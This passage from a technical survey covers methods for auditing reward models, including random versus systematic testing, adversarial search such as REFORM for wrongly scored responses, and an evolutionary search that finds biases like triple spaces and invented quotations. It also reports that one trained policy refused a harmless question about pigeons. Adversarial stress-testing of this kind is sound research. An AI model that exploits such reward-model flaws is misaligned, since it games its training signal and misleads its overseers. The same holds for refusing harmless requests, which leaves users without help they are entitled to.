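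If the partitions are equally large, a given one remains untested after $n$ random tests with probability $(1-1/k)^n$, or roughly $e^{-n/k}$. Random testing therefore needs about $-k\ln(1-x)$ tests to reach a share $x$, while the systematic tester needs $xk$. The two methods take equally long when

$$c = \frac{-\ln(1-x)}{x}.$$

With 1,000 partitions, reaching a target of 90% takes about 2,300 random tests or 900 systematic ones. A systematic test can therefore take up to 2.6 times as long as a random one before random testing becomes the faster method. For a target of 99%, the limit rises to 4.65 times, because a growing share of random tests fall in partitions that have already been tried.

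For partitions of any size, Böhme and Paul derive an approximate upper limit on $c$:

$$c_{\max} = \frac{1}{ex-ex^2}, \qquad e \approx 2.718.$$

At 90%, the limit is 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing will reach 90% sooner on average. At 99%, the limit is 37, but the bound is loose. In simulations with four distributions of partition sizes, the actual break-even point at 99% never exceeded 7.

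The same calculation works for money. Suppose it costs one cent to generate, score and check a random response, and 50 cents to prepare and run a test designed by an auditor. In this model, random testing would be the cheaper way to cover 99% of the inputs.

Coverage favors random testing, however, because large partitions count most and random tests reach them first. Böhme and Paul also counted the separate errors each method found. In the most uneven simulation, with a few huge partitions and many tiny ones, 10,000 random tests found fewer than 3 of 20 errors on average. A systematic tester could take up to 100 times as long over each test and still find as many. So a slow systematic audit can be worthwhile for rare flaws even if quick random tests would cover most responses sooner.

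The two methods also work well together. Böhme and Paul propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones once the expected time to reach a new partition exceeds the time a systematic test takes. If the partitions are equally large and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one, the switch comes when random testing has reached 80% of the partitions.

Nobody has a list of such partitions for the responses a reward model might score. A real auditor will test some of them repeatedly and miss others, so the effort an audit can take before random testing does better is probably less than the theoretical model predicts. The theoretical model also assumes that both methods are equally able to produce valid inputs. For many programs this greatly favors random testing, since nearly every random string is invalid input. Very few random strings are valid XML files,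 for example.

### Properties that apply to few inputs

Many properties apply only to inputs that meet a precondition. A binary search tree, for example, stores smaller values to the left of each node and larger ones to the right. One property is that inserting a value into a valid tree leaves it valid. If the starting tree is already out of order, the test can't reveal a fault in the insertion.

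A type-based generator knows only the kind of data required. It builds arbitrary trees, and the testing tool discards the invalid ones. This works tolerably for small search trees but breaks down when the precondition is sparse, meaning that few of the generated inputs satisfy it. If a share $v$ of the inputs is valid and the failure rate among valid inputs is $\theta$, the chance of a hit becomes

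$$1-(1-v\theta)^n.$$

With 1,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.001, a generator whose outputs are all valid has a 63% chance of finding a failure. If only 1% of its outputs are valid, the chance falls to 1%.

In *Etna*, Keles, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in practice. Etna is a platform for comparing generators on programs with planted bugs. Each task pairs a bug with a property it violates, and a generator solves the task if it exposes the bug within 60 seconds in each of ten trials.

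In the Haskell experiments, handwritten generators that produced only valid inputs solved all 167 tasks. A type-based generator for QuickCheck missed 43. The handwritten generators were significantly faster on 83 of the 124 tasks that both solved.

Another experiment compared four approaches in Rocq, a system for machine-checked proofs. The fuzzer altered type-based inputs, guided by the code they reached. Here are the results for red-black trees, a kind of search tree with extra balancing rules that make valid examples rarer:

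| Generator | Uses the precondition | Tasks not solved |
|---|---|---:|
| Type-based | No | 23 |
| Type-based fuzzer | No | 25 |
| Derived automatically from a written specification | Yes | 10 |
| Handwritten | Yes | 0 |

The two generators that used the precondition solved tasks that the other two could not, although they had no information about the planted bugs. The precondition described only what a valid tree looks like. In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, extra knowledge helped when it concerned where failures were likely, whereas the precondition only determines which inputs count as tests, and specifying that doesn't require suspecting any particular flaw.

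The fuzzer did better than the type-based generator at the harder problem of checking whether a simulated machine leaks secret data into its public results. The test requires two machine states that differ only in their secrets, and a type-based generator almost never produces such a pair. One of the fuzzers made valid pairs easier to obtain by generating one state, copying it, and then altering the pair. Fuzzers exposed roughly 30 of the bugs in at least one of ten runs, but fewer than 10 in all ten. The handwritten generator again did clearly better than both.

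Tests of reward models face a similar problem. Rewording a response should leave its score unchanged, but testing this property requires two responses with the same meaning, and two drawn independently will almost never mean the same thing. The obvious solution, which that fuzzer used, is to start with one response and alter a copy. The tester must then check that the alteration hasn't changed the meaning.

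Larger inputs don't solve the problem either. Keles and colleagues found that some search-tree bugs took more tests to find as the trees grew. One appeared only when two separately generated keys were equal, which was less likely in larger trees because their keys came from a wider range.

These results don't account for the effort of writing generators by hand. Keles and colleagues note that handwritten generators can be extremely difficult to write and that a good one can be a research result in itself. An audit's advantage over a blind search may therefore depend on work that someone has to do before the first test runs.

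### What a clean result allows one to say

Suppose that $n$ random tests find no failures. The failure rate may still be above zero, because a clean run has probability $(1-\theta)^n$. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains is

$$\theta_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 100 clean tests, the failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 wrong scores in a million responses. To show with 99% confidence that a program fails less than once in a million runs, as Hamlet and Taylor calculate, a tester needs about 4.6 million clean tests. One clean test in each of 100 subdomains supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

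The bound applies to the distribution the tester sampled from. Tests aimed at suspected flaws help find failures, but they are not a representative sample. In the example with ten subdomains, 1,000 tests in a subdomain without failures will all pass, and they provide no information about the other nine. Chen and colleagues show that the bound also holds for partition tests with proportional allocation, because these are at least as likely to hit a failure as random tests. An audit that runs the same number of tests for each of a dozen biases has no such guarantee.

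For open-ended text, it is hard to say which distribution is the right one to test on. A tester can sample prompts from a dataset and responses from a particular language model, but another model will write differently, and so will the same model after training against the reward model's scores. Suppose the tester's model produces triple spaces once in 100,000 responses. A set of 1,000 tests will then contain no triple spaces 99% of the time. A clean result would be accurate for that model's responses even if the reward model overrated triple spaces every time.

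The formula also requires independent tests. If a tester collects 20 responses to each of 50 prompts, and a flaw depends mainly on the topic of the prompt, the 1,000 tests may provide little more information than 50 independent tests. The upper bound would then be nearly 6% instead of 0.3%.

Finally, the tester sees only the failures that the oracle detects. If the oracle detects a share $d$ of them, independently of the other tests, the bound rises to about $3/(dn)$. The second frontier judge in the earlier example detected 32 of 80 failures, so $d$ was 0.4, and the bound after 1,000 clean tests would be 0.75%. If the oracle fully shares the preference that causes the failures, it detects none of them, so $d$ is zero and clean tests give no bound.

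## Search for individual responses that are scored wrongly

A tester who tries every possible input won't miss a failure by chance. The programmer Bruce Dawson recommended this for mathematical functions that take one floating-point number, because there are only about four billion such numbers. Christian and colleagues applied the idea to reward models by limiting each response to a single token. A method called REFORM instead writes responses of ordinary length and steers each one towards a wrong score. Both searches return specific responses without needing a list of attributes.

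### Scoring every one-token answer

Christian and colleagues tested ten reward models, nine of them from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard. They had each model score tokens as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and sorted each model's tokens by score. The tokens included word fragments, bits of computer code, emoji and several kinds of whitespace.

Even two models from the same developer, one built on Google's Gemma 2 and the other on Meta's Llama 3.2, produced quite different rankings. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "wonder" and "hope", and to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to violent words and slurs, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments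 of code. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness explains the low scores for slurs and training for helpfulness explains those for code.

The ten models' rankings were all positively correlated. Models close together on the leaderboard had the most similar rankings, and sharing a base model made a small additional difference. The reward models are clearly not interchangeable, but a tester can't determine from this which one is wrong, because nobody can say whether "freedom" deserves a higher score than "love".

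Changing "greatest" to "best" in the prompt made little difference, but changing it to "worst" raised the scores of negative words, as it should. With "best", nine of the ten models distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. With "worst", five models did the reverse. Christian and colleagues point out that human raters normally choose the better of two responses, not the worse. They suggest that this may make reward models less sensitive to differences among bad responses, which would be a problem when trying to steer a policy away from harmful ones.

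They also found that common words tended to score higher than rare ones. Positive words are more common in English, which could explain the pattern, so they repeated the analysis while controlling for how positive each word was. The table gives the number of models, out of ten, with a statistically significant preference for common words.

| Prompt asks for | Before the adjustment | After the adjustment |
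|---|---:|---:|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Positive meaning explains much of the effect for "best" but none of it for "worst". The remaining preference may come from the base models, which learned to predict common words before anyone trained them to score responses.

The most worrying results concern identity groups. The Llama-based model ranked "homosexuals" second from last among about 128,000 tokens, below almost all of the code fragments. A separate search for short answers to the Gemma-based model's "greatest" and "worst" questions found "Jews" among the lowest-scoring answers to both. A low score is right for the "worst" question, but low scores for both suggest that the model penalises the word regardless of the question. Christian and colleagues think this may be because such words appear disproportionately often in the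 rejected responses of preference datasets.

### What a complete ranking leaves out

A sorted list has no oracle to identify errors, so someone has to read it and notice that an entry is in the wrong place. This is easy when a group of people is ranked below computer code. But a reader who looks only at the two ends of the list will miss a word ranked 60,000th that should have been 2,000th.

Christian and colleagues partly solved this by using human rankings from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from more than 7,300 things, people and concepts. They had reward models score the same items as answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing, person or concept, and one model ranked "Sports bra" first. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the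 human ranking and 0.55 with one another.

The website's users are not a representative sample, and they answered a different question ("Which do you rank higher?"), so a correlation of 0.29 is weak evidence of failure by itself. Individual gaps can be more informative. "Black people" was about 200th in the human ranking but averaged about 6,600th in the models' rankings. The wording of the question seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

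The restriction to one token is harder to remove. With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 66 billion two-token answers. If scoring all the single tokens took an hour, scoring all the pairs would take 29 years. Christian and colleagues instead used a gradient-based search, which starts with a string of filler tokens and swaps them for others. This finds extreme answers, but it can't show that it has found them all.

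Some of these answers point to flaws that no single token could reveal. For the "greatest" question, the Gemma-based model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6 but gave "\*\*LOVE\*\*", the same word in Markdown bold, 9.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies that 99% of people would prefer the version with asterisks. Longer searches mostly produced ungrammatical strings or, among the lowest scores, jumbled code.

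All of these results also come from a handful of short questions about the best and worst things. The search would miss a flaw that appears only in medical advice or long explanations. It tested whitespace tokens only as complete answers, so the ranking couldn't reveal a bonus for triple spaces between words.

### How REFORM builds a wrongly scored response

To search among full-length responses, a tester needs some way of knowing which ones deserve a high score. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), who introduced REFORM in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, deal with this by generating responses whose quality should be known in advance. They start from a preference dataset in which each prompt $x$ has a good response $y_+$ and a bad response $y_-$. REFORM writes a new good response $y'_+$ or a new bad response $y'_-$, and counts a failure if

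$$r(x,y'_+) < r(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x,y_+) < r(x,y'_-).$$

The reward model either scores a new good response below the known bad one or scores a new bad response above the known good one.

To produce a good response with a low score, REFORM repeats three steps for every token:

1. A policy trained on the preference data proposes the five tokens it considers most likely to come next. Since the policy has learned to write preferred responses, any of the five should keep the response good.
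2. The reward model scores the unfinished response with each of the five tokens added.
3. REFORM chooses a token that makes the score low, with a correction to keep the text fluent.

Let $\pi$ be the policy, $y_{<i}$ the response so far and $V_i$ the set of five candidates. The chosen token is

$$y_i=\arg\min_{v\in V_i}\big[r(x,[y_{<i},v])-\alpha\log\pi(v\mid x,y_{<i})\big].$$

The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so subtracting it penalises tokens that the policy considers unlikely. The constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. (*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* has a plus sign here, which must be a misprint because it would favor unlikely tokens. The minus sign appears in the workshop version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026), a later paper on the same method.)

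Suppose a user has asked for something dangerous and the response so far is "That would be". The table uses invented numbers for three of the candidates.

| Next token | Policy's probability | Reward score | Total if α = 0.2 | Total if α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| dangerous | 0.60 | 2.0 | 2.10 | 2.51 |
| risky | 0.30 | 1.8 | 2.04 | 3.00 |
| DANGEROUS | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.10 | 3.50 |

REFORM selects the capitals with the small penalty, because they lower the score most, and the ordinary word with the larger one. The published code adds some randomness by converting the scores and the policy's preferences into probabilities, combining them, and drawing a token.

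REFORM uses a second policy, trained on the same data with the good and bad labels swapped, to produce a bad response with a high score. REFORM then looks for the token with the highest score, again with a bonus for fluency.

Pathmanathan and Huang score unfinished responses as a shortcut. Ideally, they would judge each token by the average final score over all the ways the response might continue, but that would take far too much computation. They rely on an earlier finding that the score of the unfinished text is a usable substitute.

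The search needs the reward model's scores but not its internals. It would not work directly on an LLM judge that only names a winner, because the search needs a numeric score for each unfinished response.

### When the policy is wrong about quality

REFORM has no separate oracle during the search. It assumes that the policy's responses really are good, or bad when the labels are swapped. Two published examples show how much the method depends on this assumption.

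One convincing reward model failure involves a prompt that asks for the most efficient way to steal and share someone's personal data. Both responses in the dataset comply, and the preferred one scores 3.4. REFORM found another compliant response, full of misspellings and invented terms, that scores 6.0. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the scores imply that 93% of people would prefer it to the dataset's preferred response.

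In the other example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The good response suggests glitter or confetti and scores 3.2, while the bad one suggests dirt or cat litter and scores 0.7. REFORM's "good" response refuses to help, in rambling and partly garbled sentences, and scores −3.6. This score counts as a failure because a harmless refusal should outrank a suggestion that might cause an allergic reaction. But many people would find the refusal useless, so the low score may be deserved.

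A policy can also share the reward model's errors, since both learned from the same preferences. If crowdworkers favored padding, the policy trained on swapped labels will tend to avoid it, so REFORM is unlikely to generate a padded bad response that scores too high. It would probably miss triple spaces too, because an extra space is rarely among a policy's five most likely tokens.

### Comparison with methods that don't follow the score

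Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless data and on BeaverTails, a safety dataset from Peking University. For each dataset, they trained a reward model based on Mistral 7B, a small open language model, and used 512 test examples.

Pathmanathan and Huang compared REFORM with two baselines that get no token-by-token guidance from the reward model. In random perturbation, a language model is told to change a response at random. In attribute-based prompting, a language model edits a named attribute of the response, such as clarity or verbosity. Every method had one attempt per example. They then measured how fluent the resulting responses were, how often they reversed the order of the scores, and whether they were still good or bad as intended. For this last check, they used Google's Gemini to rate how harmful each response was.

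Both baselines found bad responses that scored too high, but did poorly at finding good responses that scored too low. REFORM was better than both at finding these underrated good responses. It was roughly comparable to the baselines on bad responses, though it found fewer failures there than among good ones. When the policy could propose ten or more tokens instead of five, REFORM found more overrated bad responses, but they were less readable. Pathmanathan and Huang kept the limit at five to avoid adding meaningless text to the training data.

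They argue that the baselines are weak because failures depend on the particular reward model, so general ways of editing text will miss many of them. An example in the workshop version supports this. Without being told to try other languages, REFORM produced responses that exploited a multilingual weakness in a reward model based on Qwen 2.5, a Chinese open model. It did not do so with the Mistral-based model.

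The comparison is not clear-cut, partly because REFORM gets far more information from its single attempt. A 512-token response involves 2,560 scores for unfinished text. Attribute-based prompting also tells the language model to make a bad response better than the good one, or a good response worse than the bad one, so if the edit succeeds, the reversed score is correct. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that such edits can change whether a response is good or bad, and they value the method mainly for explaining reward models.

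The third reason is that the reward models were not very accurate. They ranked 37% of ordinary Helpful–Harmless test pairs wrongly, and 31% of the BeaverTails pairs. An exact copy of the good response would count as a newly found failure in all of those cases under the success rate formula as written, so a success rate of 40% on Helpful–Harmless would mean very little. It is also unclear how well the results carry over to more accurate reward models.

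### Repairing the reward model

Pathmanathan and Huang used the failures to retrain the reward model. They chose the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which the model already separated most clearly, because earlier work suggested that these pairs have the most influence on training. For each pair, REFORM generated a new good response and a new bad one. It kept a new response only if it reversed the order of the scores. It then added the response to the training data with the correct order, pairing new good responses with the old bad ones and new bad responses with the old good ones.

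This enlarged the Helpful–Harmless data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790, and BeaverTails from 73,907 to 81,297. Both increases are almost exactly two new pairs for each one selected. Either nearly every attempt succeeded, which would be surprising given the lower coverage of bad responses, or the totals include responses from failed attempts that were later removed.

Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly after retraining, from 63.3% to 62.7% on Helpful–Harmless and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails (3 and 9 pairs out of 512). These retrained models had been trained from scratch on the combined data. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing BeaverTails model further on the new pairs alone, accuracy dropped to 51.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Adding a penalty for changing the model's internal representations raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

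To see whether the repair had made the models more robust, they altered the good responses in the test set in four ways:

- making the text longer and wordier
- putting harmful words in capitals
- repeating harmful words
- misspelling harmful words

They measured the relative drop in the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly after each change. A fall from 64% to 48%, for example, is a drop of 25%. Some individual scores changed greatly. In one case, the original model gave a response 4.6 but gave a wordier version of it −15.4.

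Retraining made the models more robust on average, though slightly less so for capitals. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2026) reports an average improvement of 35–45% across the Mistral and Qwen models. In the 2025 experiments, REFORM also produced more robust models than RRM, which creates extra pairs from responses already in the dataset and used about seven times as much training data.

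The test only detects changes that make a good response lose. The imaginary reward model that overrates padding would pass the wordiness test perfectly, since the padded good response still beats the bad one. So the results show that the retrained models are less likely to score good responses too low because of odd wording, but the models may still score responses too high because of it.

### Policies trained with the repaired model

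Pathmanathan and Huang also checked whether the repaired reward models still helped improve a policy's responses. They used best-of-N sampling with 16 responses per prompt, and they trained policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and with direct preference optimization (DPO). For DPO, the reward model labelled pairs of responses as better and worse, and the policy then learned from those labels.

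With the Mistral-based reward model and BeaverTails, all three methods made responses somewhat less harmful and left them about as readable as before. Diversity changed little. After PPO, responses varied slightly more in wording and slightly less in meaning. After DPO, they varied slightly less in both. The Qwen-based reward model gave broadly similar results.

Gemini rated responses for harm from 1 (declining a harmful request or steering away from it) to 5 (fulfilling it completely), so a policy that refused everything would get a perfect score. Several of REFORM's published examples of underrated good responses are refusals, and retraining the reward model on them could plausibly make it score refusals higher. After PPO, one policy responded to a question about controlling pigeons by saying it did not know whether it was allowed to answer directly. One response is weak evidence, but a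 test of helpfulness on harmless questions would have been a useful check.

There is also some evidence that the repair worked as intended. A factual answer to "What is crack cocaine?" scored −19.6 under the original model and 6.1 under the repaired one. Instructions for robbing a gas station still scored below zero, though their score rose from −13.4 to −4.8.

Pathmanathan and Huang argue that a reward model that tolerates misspellings and odd capitals doesn't necessarily encourage them, because the original policy limits which responses can be reinforced. Best-of-N sampling can choose only from responses that policy writes, and the two training methods penalise moving far from it. If the policy doesn't write garbled text, the reward model has none to reinforce. This argument relies on the original policy spelling well, and it holds only as long as training doesn't move the policy very far.

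### Whether examples are enough

Thousands of wrongly scored responses don't by themselves show what is wrong with the reward model, because they might come from thousands of unrelated errors or from a few recurring flaws. Pathmanathan and Huang describe REFORM as a way of finding failures and leave the reasons to a later analysis of the examples.

They reply that repair needs examples more than explanations. Training a reward model requires pairs of responses in the right order, and the loss function cannot use a sentence such as "the model overrates misspelled text". Finding many failures with little effort is then more useful than explaining a few of them. The retraining results support this, at least when the new pairs make up about a tenth of the data and training starts from scratch.

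Without explanations, it is harder for a developer to tell whether the repair worked. Running REFORM again would produce new failures, and fewer of them would be encouraging, but the developer couldn't tell whether a particular flaw had gone or had merely become harder to reach. Pathmanathan and Huang searched for failures without a predefined list, but their evidence of robustness comes from four kinds of change that they named in advance. None of the four covers the multilingual weakness in the Qwen-based model, for instance, so the tests can't show whether retraining fixed it.

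A description such as "overrates misspelled text" can also be tested on any reward model, whereas a response written to exploit one model may score normally on another. Descriptions come either from a person who reads the failures or from a search designed to produce them directly.

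## Search for biases that can be described in words

A language model can read responses and their scores and generate hypotheses to test about what the reward model is rewarding. Wang and colleagues built a search around this idea that produces short descriptions, such as "Triple spaces between words", and measures how strongly the reward model favors each described feature.

### Two measurements for each candidate

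To measure a preference for an attribute, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each response so that it had the attribute but stayed as similar as possible otherwise. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. For a prompt $x$, let $y_1$ be the version with attribute $A$ and $y_0$ the version without it. The reward model's bias strength is the average difference in score over prompts and pairs:

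$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big].$$

An LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the same pairs. Its verdict $j$ is 1 if it prefers the version with the attribute, 0 if it prefers the other version and 0.5 for a tie. The average is

$$J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[j(x,y_1,y_0)\big].$$

The attribute counts as a bias if $R(A)>0$ and $J(A)<0.5$, which means the reward model favors it on average and the judge does not. Suppose adding triple spaces to four responses changes their scores by 0.9, 1.4, −0.2 and 1.1, and the judge prefers normal spacing three times and calls one tie. Then $R(A)$ is 0.8 and $J(A)$ is 0.125, so triple spacing counts as a bias.

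Claude serves as the judge because human reviewers would cost much more. The search will therefore miss biases that Claude shares with the reward model, as well as those involving attributes to which Claude is indifferent. For example, ending answers to Python questions with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward model's score by about 0.9, which implies that 72% of people would prefer the version with the phrase. That is too large an increase for a stock phrase, but it didn't qualify as a bias because the judge's average was exactly 0.50, indicating no preference either way.

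Wang and colleagues considered defining bias without rewriting responses, by comparing the average score of sampled responses that have the attribute with the average of those that don't. They rejected this definition because some attributes are too rare to sample. It would also confuse the attribute's effect with other causes of a higher score. For example, responses with headings might score higher because better models write more headings.

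Rewriting has a similar weakness if an edit changes more than the attribute. Wang and colleagues told the rewriting models to make minimal changes and steered the search away from attributes that would require major ones. They also checked the results:

- For 16 of the 17 attributes they eventually tested, at least 91% of the rewrites contained the attribute. The exception was long bullet points, at 77%.
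- GPT-5 mini graded how well each rewrite avoided unnecessary changes, and gave more than 95% of them a 9 or 10 out of 10.
- A language model that saw only the pairs had to guess the attribute. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as having essentially or exactly the right meaning.

Language models did all this checking, so they could have overlooked the same unintended changes that the rewriters introduced.

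### How the search proposes and refines candidates

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as everyday how-to guides, medical advice and workplace emails. Wang and colleagues wrote the list of topics by hand, and language models wrote the prompts. The topics are narrow because a preference may exist only for some kinds of question. This reward model was neutral about lists on a broad mixture of prompts, with a bias strength of 0.02, but the strength was 2.30 on requests for how-to guides.

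The main search worked as follows:

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.
2. Another language model read several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposed attributes that might explain the differences. After merging similar proposals, the search started with 64 candidates.
3. The search measured $R(A)$ and $J(A)$ for every candidate on a small batch of prompts and kept the 16 most promising.
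4. A language model wrote four variations of each survivor. The search measured these together with the survivors on a new batch and again kept 16. It repeated this step until it had completed five rounds of measurement, keeping ten candidates at the end.

In the proposal step, Wang and colleagues reversed the scores, so that the answers with the highest rewards appeared to have the lowest, and asked the language model for features common in the low-scoring answers. This encouraged it to look for faults in answers that the reward model had rated highly. They also didn't mention reward model biases, in case the language model recited well-known ones.

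Selection has to balance a high $R(A)$ against a low $J(A)$. A candidate is on the Pareto frontier if no other candidate is at least as good on both and better on one. The search selects the candidates on the frontier, then those on the frontier of the remainder, and so on until it has enough. This keeps some candidates that are extreme on only one measure. For example, if the judge always rejects an attribute, only another attribute that it always rejects can keep the first off the frontier, even if the reward model also gives the first a low score.

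### Validation with three rewriting models

GPT-5 mini did all the rewriting during the search, so a candidate could do well because of some peculiarity in how it adds the attribute. For validation, Wang and colleagues used new prompts and added two rewriters, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They kept a candidate only if the pooled results met both conditions with a p-value below 0.05, after multiplying the p-value by the number of candidates tested. They then removed duplicates by hand, along with attributes that people would not consider undesirable.

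This left 17 candidates, which they tested on further unseen prompts, requiring a significant effect with at least two of the three rewriters. They ordered the three p-values as $p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3$ and used $2p_2$ as the combined value. If only one rewriter showed a real effect, the other two p-values would be due to chance, and $p_2$ would be at least as large as the smaller of them. Doubling $p_2$ allows for the two chances of getting a low value. They then multiplied the combined value by 17, the number of candidates, and set the threshold at 0.01, so $p_2$ had to be below about 0.0003.

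### Ten biases in a leading reward model

The reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the 17 candidates were significant for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows seven of the candidates, with results for the rewriters in the order GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku and Grok.

| Topic | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) | Both significant |
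|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Yes |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Yes |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 | Yes |
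| Unethical behaviour | Common mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Yes |
| Python debugging | Ending with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long bullet points or paragraphs | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | No |

The last row shows why the extra rewriters were useful. If GPT-5 mini had been the only rewriter, long bullet points would have looked like the strongest bias, but most of the effect disappeared with the other two.

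The two-out-of-three rule tests the reward model and the judge separately, so each can pass with a different pair of rewriters. In the row about getting caught, the reward model clearly favored the attribute when GPT-5 mini or Claude Haiku did the rewriting, while the judge disfavored it when GPT-5 mini or Grok did. Only GPT-5 mini's rewrites clearly met both conditions. The same happened with another of the ten, advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory. These two findings are less secure than the other eight.

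Length may also be a problem in several published pairs, which start from a refusal of only a few words. In one, the original response to a question about chemtrails is "I can't help with that", and the rewritten version adds a suggestion to speak with a mental health professional. The rewritten version may score higher because of this advice, or because the reward model gives a higher score to a refusal with almost any extra sentence than to a bare refusal. Adding an unrelated sentence of the same length would help separate the two explanations. The triple-space result doesn't have this problem, because both versions contain the same words.

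People may also disagree with the judge about some of the ten attributes. One is a short checklist for reporting unethical behaviour to a platform or the police. Claude preferred responses without it, but some readers would find it useful. It is much clearer that extra spaces and invented quotations should not raise a score.

### How the search reached triple spaces

None of the sampled responses on political opinions had triple spaces between words, so a search that only described the samples could not have found this bias. The search that found it started from a typo in one response and took three steps. The measurements at each step come from a small batch of prompts.

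| Step | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spaces between words | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces | 0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalised the first two attributes, typos and doubled words, so a search that kept only candidates with a positive $R(A)$ would have dropped this line of candidates at the start. It survived because the filter removes only a limited share of the candidates with low reward-model scores, and because the judge rejected both attributes almost every time, which put them near the Pareto frontier. The language model then happened to move from doubled words to doubled spaces.

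Wang and colleagues also measured the triple-space bias 240 times on each of the 20 topics. The preference for triple spaces was strongest when people sought confirmation of a conspiracy theory (+2.37) or asked about the model's consciousness (+2.31). The bias was clearly positive on 11 topics and clearly negative on seven. Triple spaces lowered the score of workplace emails by 3.68 and of short scientific explanations by 2.34.

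The average over the 20 topics is only 0.07. A test of triple spaces on an even mixture of these topics would have shown almost no effect, because the differences between topics would have nearly cancelled out. Searching topic by topic therefore probably mattered as much as the evolutionary method. "Overrates triple spaces" is also an incomplete description of this reward model, since it penalises them heavily in some kinds of writing.

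### From a false quotation to invented details

One of the topics was plausible-sounding events that never happened. A good response would say it can't confirm the event. The search found that the reward model preferred responses that added a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency. In one example, a user asks whether an update to the video game *Elden Ring* secretly enabled play between consoles and PCs. The original response says it can't verify this, and the rewritten version adds an invented statement from the game's developer.

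Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was a special case of a broader bias. Before seeing the test results, they wrote their own attribute, which called for specific, subtly false details about the fictitious event. Its bias strength was 2.52, about twice that of the quotation, yet the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a bias strength of 2.52 implies that 93% of people would prefer the false version.

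The search had found a real preference but described it too narrowly. A developer who trained the reward model only to distrust unsourced quotations might leave most of the problem in place. People found the broader description by reading the search's result and making their own guess, so the search was still a useful source of ideas.

### Whether several rounds are better than one

A simpler search would propose all the candidates at once, test them and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared this flat search with versions of three and five rounds. Each version proposed 320 candidates in total. The flat and five-round searches both started with 64 candidates, but the flat search immediately added four variations of each, while the five-round search added 64 variations in each of the next four rounds.

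Counting the biases found would reward a search for rephrasing the same bias many times. They therefore sorted the biases from strongest to weakest and discounted each one according to its similarity to those before it:

$$\text{DABS}=\sum_i R(A_i)\Big(1-\max_{j<i}s_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between two descriptions, as measured by a text embedding model, and DABS stands for diversity-adjusted bias strength. Suppose a search finds biases with strengths of 2.0 and 1.5. If their descriptions have a similarity of 0.8, the second adds only 0.3, for a total of 2.3.

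The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the flat one. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, because of the cost, and only six topics produced biases that passed validation. A lucky mutation could greatly change the result of a single run, as the history of the triple-space bias suggests. They call the trend qualitative and say firm conclusions would require more runs.

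There is still good reason to expect several rounds to help. Varying the candidates can produce attributes that are absent from the samples, whereas an experiment with planted biases suggested that the proposal step alone works best when some responses have the attribute and others don't. A longer search also retests the remaining candidates on new prompts, which should remove some that did well by luck. The flat search also wrote variations, but it did so before it had any measurements for choosing which candidates to vary.

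On 13 of the 20 topics, the search found no bias that passed validation. Wang and colleagues leave open whether the reward model has biases on those topics, and they expect more capable language models to find more biases. They tested only the Skywork-V2 family, mainly because of the cost of the Claude judge, so it's not yet known how well the search works on other reward models.

### BiasScope starts with seven known biases

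Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, describe a search for biases in LLM judges instead of reward models. It starts with a library of seven known ones:

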